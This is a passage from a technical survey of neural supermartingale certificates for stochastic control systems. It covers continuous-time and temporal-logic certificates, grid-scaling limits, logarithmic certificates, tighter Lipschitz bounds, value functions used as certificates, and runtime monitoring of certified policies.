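For the integer walk with V(x) = 2^(x−5), γ is 7/8 and λ is 32. V rises by at most 16 in any step on the way to 10, so N is 1 and the bound improves from 96.9% to 97.3%. The walk needs at least five steps to get from 5 to 10, and using N = 5 instead gives 98.4%.

Žikelić and colleagues describe the new bound as exponentially tighter in λ. With γ = 0.99, λ = 100 and values of L_V and Δ from the nine-room system, the bound on failure drops from 1% to about 0.14%. The improvement is exponential only if γ stays fixed as λ grows. Their conversion of an ordinary RASM gives γ = 1 − ε/λ, which approaches 1 for large λ, and the factor γ^N then tends to exp(−ε/(L_V·Δ)). Because V cannot fall by more than L_V·Δ in a step, ε is at most L_V·Δ, so the bound improves by a factor of at most about 2.7. For a larger improvement, the verifier would have to establish a smaller γ directly.

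### Continuous time

Physical systems move continuously, and a proof about discrete steps does not cover what happens between them. In continuous time there is no next state at which to evaluate V, so its average rate of change takes the place of the expected decrease. For a system with drift f and noise of strength g, which standard notation writes as dx = f(x, π(x))dt + g(x)dW, that rate is

∇V(x)·f(x, π(x)) + ½·tr(g(x)ᵀ·∇²V(x)·g(x))

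For a continuous-time system, the expected rate of change of the certificate V must be at most −ε everywhere outside the target. This rate is the sum of the change due to the drift and the effect of the noise, which depends on the curvature of V. The verifier doesn't have to average over disturbances as it does in discrete time, but it has to bound the first and second derivatives of a neural network. A ReLU network has kinks where these derivatives do not exist, so V needs smooth activation functions.

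Neustroev and colleagues (2025) introduced neural supermartingale certificates for continuous-time systems in *Neural Continuous-Time Supermartingale Certificates*. They certified bounds on the probability that nonlinear benchmark systems reach a region, avoid one, or eventually stay in one.

### Temporal-logic properties

Many requirements concern a system's entire infinite run. A delivery robot, for example, may have to return to its charger repeatedly or eventually answer every request. Engineers write such requirements in linear temporal logic, whose formulas express a subset of the ω-regular properties. A finite automaton can track each of these properties by reading which labelled regions the system visits. The certificate is then a function of both the system's state and the automaton's state.

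The Streett condition, one standard form for these properties, requires that for each given pair of regions A and B, the run either visits A only finitely often or visits B infinitely often. A Streett supermartingale proves this with a nonnegative function V that falls by at least ε on average at visits to A, may rise by a limited amount at visits to B, and does not rise on average elsewhere. If the system stopped visiting B, V could no longer rise on average, and since V cannot fall below zero, the visits to A would also have to stop. *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems* (Abate, 2025) traces the rule to a convergence theorem by Robbins and Siegmund.

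This certificate covers only properties that hold with probability 1. *Quantitative Supermartingale Certificates* (Abate, Giacobbe and Roy, 2025) and *Supermartingale Certificates for Quantitative Omega-regular Verification and Control* (Henzinger, Mallik and colleagues, 2025) extend it to other probabilities. To prove that a property holds with probability at least p, both papers use two functions. One shows that the system leaves some region with probability at most 1 − p. The other shows that the system almost surely satisfies the property as long as it stays in that region.

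Abate and colleagues proved that a suitable region always exists if adding or removing a finite beginning of the run never changes whether the property holds. The bound can then be made as close to the true probability as desired. Their example is a gambler who starts with 10 units and, in each round, wins one unit with probability 0.51 or loses one with probability 0.49. The probability of ruin is (49/51)¹⁰, or about 67%. No RSM for ruin can exist, because ruin is not certain. If the region contains all fortunes below 50, the proven lower bound on the probability of ruin is 62%. Extending the region to all fortunes below 100 raises the bound to 66%.

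Henzinger and colleagues bound the probability of leaving the region with a different inequality that also uses a limit on how much V changes per step. If V starts at η < 0, falls by at least ε per step on average, and has one-step changes within an interval of length M, the probability that it ever reaches 0 is at most exp(8εη/M²). In the integer walk, the straight line V(x) = x − 10 starts at −5, falls by 0.5 per step on average, and changes by between −1 and 1 per step, so the probability of failure is at most exp(−5), or 0.7%. With this inequality, a straight line guarantees a success probability of at least 99.3%, whereas x/5 guaranteed only 50% as a RASM.

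Both 2025 papers searched for polynomial certificates rather than neural ones. A polynomial's expected next value has an explicit formula, so a solver can check the conditions exactly. Abate and colleagues tested their method on several systems with infinitely many states, and Henzinger and colleagues tested theirs on random walks. Replacing the polynomials with neural networks is not straightforward. If a run may stay forever outside both A and B, V cannot strictly decrease there, and the grid check has the same difficulty as with the older stability certificate.

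A type of certificate is complete if every system with a given property has a certificate for it. Abate and Ichtchenko (2026) proved that, for systems with countably many states, such as programs with integer counters, their certificates are complete for ω-regular properties that hold almost surely. For properties that hold with other probabilities, the certificates are complete up to an arbitrarily small error. The proof reduces each property to two simpler tasks: showing that the system almost surely enters certain regions, and bounding the probability that it leaves them.

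Abate and Ichtchenko give the example of a gambler who tosses a fair coin while solvent and a slightly unfavourable one while in debt. The gambler almost surely ends up in debt forever, but the mean time to first fall into debt is infinite, so an RSM cannot prove even that the gambler almost surely falls into debt once. They therefore build on newer rules for almost-sure termination that do not require a finite mean time. Their contribution is theoretical and does not involve neural networks. The reduction also holds for continuous state spaces such as a pendulum's, but the completeness of the resulting certificates does not extend to them.

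## What limits the method: dimension, high probabilities and the accuracy of the model

Most of the neural certificates described so far cover systems with two state variables, and few guarantee a success probability much above 95%. A drone has about twelve state variables (position, orientation and their rates of change), and a safety requirement may allow only one failure in a million. More state variables and higher required probabilities both increase the computation needed for the grid check. Even a finished proof applies only to the system as modelled.

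### The size of the grid

The verifier covers the state space with box-shaped cells and checks the point at the centre of each. The Lipschitz constants measure distance by adding up the differences in all coordinates. With d state variables, a cell therefore has to extend at most τ/d from its centre in each direction, so that every state in it lies within τ of the centre. The cell's sides are then 2τ/d long, and a box with sides of length 1 needs (d/(2τ))^d points. For a mesh of τ = 0.01, this gives:

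| State variables | Grid points |
|---|---|
| 2 | 10,000 |
| 3 | 3.4 million |
| 4 | 1.6 billion |
| 6 | 730 trillion |
| 12 | 2 × 10³³ |

Halving the mesh multiplies the number of points by 2^d.

At each grid point, the verifier also has to bound V over every cell of the disturbance space. With ten cells per noise component, two components need 100 cells and four need 10,000. A system with four state variables and noise on each would take 16 trillion interval calculations for a single pass over the grid.

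### Why high probabilities need steep certificates

A reach-avoid supermartingale (RASM) has to rise from at most 1 on the initial states to at least 1/(1−p) on the unsafe states. If dist is the smallest distance between an initial and an unsafe state, the Lipschitz constant of V therefore satisfies

L_V ≥ (1/(1−p) − 1)/dist

The numerator is 9 for p = 0.9 and 999,999 for p = 0.999999.

A steep V does no harm where it also falls fast, but it cannot fall fast at the initial states. V is at most 1 there and nonnegative everywhere, so its expected decrease is at most 1. The margin τ·K cannot exceed that decrease, and K is at least as large as L_V. If dist is 1 and p is 0.999999, the mesh around the initial states must be below about one millionth. A grid that fine over a unit square would have a trillion points.

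### Taking the logarithm

*Policy Verification in Stochastic Dynamical Systems Using Logarithmic Neural Certificates*, published at CAV 2025, avoids these large values by training a network to represent the logarithm of a RASM. A logarithmic RASM (logRASM) is a continuous function V, which may be negative, that meets three conditions:

- V(x) ≤ 0 for every initial state x.
- V(x) ≥ log(1/(1−p)) for every unsafe state x.
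- There is a number ε > 0 such that log E[exp(V(f(x, π(x), ω)))] ≤ V(x) − ε for every state x outside the target at which V(x) < log(1/(1−p)).

If V is a logRASM, then exp(V) is a RASM, so V proves the same property. The lower bound on the Lipschitz constant becomes log(1/(1−p))/dist, whose numerator is only 13.8 for p = 0.999999. Each tenfold reduction in the allowed failure probability, 1−p, adds 2.3 to the numerator.

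In exchange, the third condition is harder to meet than an ordinary expected decrease. By Jensen's inequality, the logarithm of the average of exp(V) is at least the average of V, because the exponential gives large values more weight. (The paper calls the new condition easier at this point, but its next sentence only makes sense if the condition is harder.)

The integer walk from the reach-avoid example shows that the exchange is worthwhile. The logarithm of 2^(x−5) is the straight line V(x) = 0.69·(x − 5). It falls by 0.35 per step on average, but only log(8/7), or 0.13, of that counts toward the logRASM condition. This amount is the same at every state, whereas the expected decrease of 2^(x−5) was as small as 0.008 and its steepest rise was 16 per unit. Relative to its steepness, the logarithm's smallest decrease is about 400 times larger, which on a continuous state space would allow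 a mesh about 400 times coarser.

The grid check must preserve this advantage. Moving from a grid point to another state in its cell raises V after one step by at most τ·K, where K = L_V·L_f·(L_π + 1), and so multiplies exp(V) by at most exp(τ·K). The verifier can therefore subtract τ·K from V itself, whereas a margin subtracted from exp(V) would have to be large enough for the steepest part of exp(V). K only needs to cover the value of V after the step, because interval arithmetic bounds how much the present value varies within the cell.

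In the paper's example, p is 0.9999 and V is at least 5 throughout a cell. The paper's figures are consistent with K = 20 and τ = 0.001, although it gives 20 as the value of a different constant. The logarithmic check then requires the expected value of exp(V) after one step to be below 145.5, compared with a current value of at least 148.4. The direct check would require that expected value to be below −51.6, which is impossible because exp(V) is always positive. The direct check would need a mesh 68 times finer to reach the same limit of 145.5, or about 4,600 times as many points in two dimensions.

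### Tighter Lipschitz constants and local refinement

The exact Lipschitz constant of a neural network is intractable to compute, so earlier verifiers multiplied together a bound for each layer. This overestimates the constant when the inputs that one layer stretches most have little effect on the next layer. The paper gives an example with two inputs, two hidden ReLU neurons and one output:

- hidden neuron 1 receives 4a − b
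- hidden neuron 2 receives −a + b
- the output is neuron 1 plus twice neuron 2

The first layer can stretch a change in a by a factor of up to 4 + 1 = 5, and the second by up to 2, so the product of the bounds is 10. Weighted norms reflect that neuron 1 affects the output only half as much as neuron 2. With a weight of 1/2 on neuron 1, the first layer's factor is 4/2 + 1 = 3, and the product falls to 6. An algorithm works backwards from the output to find the best weights for every layer.

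A second improvement splits ReLU into a linear half and an absolute-value half, using max(0, z) = z/2 + |z|/2. For the linear half, the two layers can be multiplied together before taking the bound, which gives 2a + b and a factor of 2. Averaging this with the factor of 6 for the absolute-value half gives a bound of 4. This is the network's exact Lipschitz constant, because the output changes by 4 per unit of a when only neuron 1 is active.

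These bounds have to be quick to compute as well as tight, because the loop recomputes them whenever the networks change. The new method took 0.2 seconds on the networks from the experiments. LipBaB, a dedicated solver, took 0.5 seconds to return a first bound, which was 40% larger on average, and it usually needed more than 100 seconds to find a tighter bound than the new method's.

The verifier also refines the grid only where the check fails, so cells that have already passed need no further check. If V falls by D at a failing point, in the sense of the logRASM condition, the margin is smaller than D once the mesh is below D/K. The verifier sets a target mesh of about 0.8·D/K, because V may fall by less at nearby points, and it limits how far it refines in one round.

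### What the improvements achieved

The experiments compared versions of the loop with and without these improvements on four tasks with two state variables. The table shows the highest probability the loop certified within 30 minutes for at least eight of ten random seeds, out of seven values from 80% to 99.9999%.

| Task | Neither improvement | Tighter constants only | Logarithm only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
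| Linear system | 99.9% | 99.99% | 99.9999% | 99.9999% |
| Linear system, harder layout | none | none | 99% | 99.9999% |
| Inverted pendulum | 80% | 90% | 99.9999% | 99.9999% |
| Collision avoidance | 80% | 99% | 99.9999% | 99.9999% |

With both improvements, certifying a probability of 99.9999% took between 42 and 175 seconds on average. The logarithm accounted for most of the gain, although the harder layout needed both. These policies had been pre-trained with a penalty on their Lipschitz constants. The loop also certified many policies from four other reinforcement-learning algorithms that used no such penalty, but no single set of training settings worked for every task.

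Verification was harder in higher dimensions. With three state variables, the method certified a probability of 99.9999% for an enlarged version of the linear system in about 450 seconds. For a robot moving in a plane, it certified 99.99% in about 400 seconds but failed at 99.9999%. In a preliminary test with four state variables, it certified 99.99% within 90 minutes for only five of ten seeds. The improvements allow a coarser mesh, but the number of mesh points still grows exponentially with the dimension.

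### Using value functions as certificates

Reinforcement learning often trains a second network that resembles a certificate. It estimates the value function, the total reward a policy can expect from each state, with each reward multiplied by a discount factor γ < 1 for every step of delay. *Value Functions as Supermartingale Certificates* (Abate, Contro and colleagues, 2026) proves that subtracting the value function from a constant gives a Streett supermartingale if the rewards are suitable, the policy satisfies the property with probability 1, and certain average waiting times have a common bound.

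Suppose a robot earns a reward of 1 at every step from its arrival onwards. Each step before arrival brings these rewards one step closer and removes one factor of γ from their discount, so the value function rises on average. The value function is at most 1/(1−γ), and subtracting it from this maximum gives a nonnegative function that falls on average until the robot arrives.

The size of that decrease depends heavily on the discount factor γ. The robot on the even slope needs 1,800 steps on average. With γ = 0.99, a common choice in reinforcement learning, the expected decrease at the start is only about 2 × 10⁻⁸, which a grid check could hardly confirm. With γ = 0.9999 it is about 0.84, so γ has to suit the length of the task.

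The paper gives two reward designs for a general Streett condition. The first requires knowing the states from which the system will never visit A or B again, which is usually unrealistic. The second needs only the specification, because it rewards visits to B and penalises visits to A outside B. However, the resulting certificate stays exactly constant on average at states outside both regions, and the grid check cannot confirm this.

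Abate and colleagues tested the result on a slippery maze with 400 cells and eight temporal-logic specifications, calculating the value functions exactly. The certificates were valid for all eight policies that satisfied their specification with probability 1 and invalid for the eight that did not. Neural value functions, which they leave to future work, would only be approximate. Using them might avoid the need to train a separate certificate, but a verifier would still have to check the resulting certificate over the whole state space.

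### Monitoring the deployed system

A verified certificate is a proof about the model's function f and disturbance distribution d. If a floor is more slippery than in the model, or a motor has weakened, the proof may no longer apply. In October 2026, Giacobbe and colleagues introduced a monitor that checks for such failures while the system runs.

Without randomness, a single step on which V fails to fall would reveal the problem. In a random system V often rises by chance, so the monitor has to accumulate evidence, which it does by betting. It starts with a wealth of 1. Before each step it chooses a stake λ between 0 and 1, and after the step it calculates

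score = (V(x(t+1)) − V(x(t)) + ε)/B

The number B is large enough to keep the score from falling below −1. The monitor then multiplies its wealth by 1 + λ·score. If V falls by at least ε on average, the expected score is at most zero, so the wealth cannot grow in expectation, whatever the betting strategy. The wealth is therefore a nonnegative supermartingale, and by the inequality behind RASMs, the probability that it ever reaches 1/δ is at most δ. The monitor raises an alarm when the wealth reaches this level. For δ = 0.05, the level is 20 and the chance of a false alarm is at most 5%, however long the system runs.

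For the robot on the slope, with V(x) = x, ε = 0.005 and B = 0.02, a forward step scores −1/4 and a slip scores 3/4. The average score is zero when the robot slips on a quarter of its steps. With a stake of 0.5, each forward step multiplies the wealth by 0.875 and each slip multiplies it by 1.375, so the wealth tends to grow if slips make up more than about 30% of the steps. With a smaller stake, the test can detect a smaller increase in slipping, but more slowly.

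The monitor sets its stake by predicting the next score from past ones. It can weight all past scores equally, or give more weight to recent ones or to those from nearby states. The table shows how many of 50 runs led to an alarm in four settings where the certificate's condition was known to fail.

| Change to the system | Steps at which the condition fails | Equal weights | Recent scores | Nearby states |
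|---|---|---|---|---|
| Building loses 8% of its heating | 25% | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| Tanks with burst probability 0.45 | 11% | 0 | 0 | 34 |
| Linear system loses 5% of its control input | 100% | 19 | 12 | 16 |
| Linear system loses 20% of its control input | 100% | 50 | 50 | 50 |

Spatial weighting helps when the condition fails only in part of the state space, because good scores elsewhere would otherwise hide the bad ones. Across all 18 control settings, it raised alarms in 83.8% of runs, compared with 29.7% for equal weights.

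A small violation can go undetected even if it occurs at every step, as happened with the 5% loss of control. The number of steps sufficient to make an alarm likely grows with the inverse square of the average score. The 5% loss produced an average score about a quarter as large as the 20% loss did, so detecting it should take roughly sixteen times as long. The absence of an alarm is therefore weak evidence that the certificate still holds.

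For neural certificates, Giacobbe and colleagues used 16 pairs of controllers and certificates trained with the logarithmic method and changed the dynamics in 48 ways. With ε = 0, which tests only whether V rises on average, spatial weighting led to alarms in 43.1% of runs and the other two weightings in about 11%. They report exact expected changes in V for the control benchmarks but not for these systems, so the alarm rates can't be used to determine how many violations the monitor missed.

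### A broken certificate and a broken property

An alarm is evidence that V no longer falls as required, but the system may still reach its target. In the full version of the robot example, the slope steepens between distances 3 and 7 from the target. The probability of slipping there rises from 1/4 to a peak of 1/4 + a at distance 5. For any a > 0, the expected decrease in V(x) = x is less than 0.005 on this stretch, so the original certificate is no longer valid.

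If a is 0.1, the robot slips 35% of the time at the steepest point, but its distance still falls by 0.003 per step on average, so the same function V is a ranking supermartingale with ε = 0.003. The robot still arrives with probability 1, and the bound on its mean arrival time rises from 2,000 steps to about 3,300. The same reasoning works for every a below 1/4.

At a = 0.5, the robot moves away from the target on average when its distance is between 4 and 6, so V(x) = x is no longer a valid certificate for any ε. The robot still arrives with probability 1, because it always has some chance of getting past the steep stretch and can try again without limit. But its mean arrival time, calculated directly, is above 10⁴⁰ steps, which makes it useless in practice. After an alarm, it is therefore worth checking both whether the robot still arrives and how much the bound on its arrival time has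 changed.

### Keeping a guarantee when the model changes

If the dynamics have changed only in a known region, a new proof may be unnecessary. *VeRecycle* (Lutz, Spaan and Lukina, 2025) treats every visit to that region as a failure. If V is at least m ≥ 1 there, the old RASM still guarantees success with probability min(p, 1 − 1/m), whatever the new dynamics are. In the paper's example of a robot moving between two rooms, a change in another room lowers the guarantee from 88% to 70%, and calculating the new guarantee takes about a thousand times less computation than certifying the system again.

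A certificate can also allow for an inaccurate model. Mallik and Žikelić (2026), in *Supermartingale Certificates for Parametric MDPs*, treat unknown parameters, such as the strength of a drift, as extra state variables that never change, so one certificate covers a range of parameter values. They computed polynomial certificates for one-dimensional random walks with one or two unknown parameters, and some runs still exceeded their 15-minute time limit. For a neural certificate checked on a grid, each unknown parameter would add a dimension to the grid.
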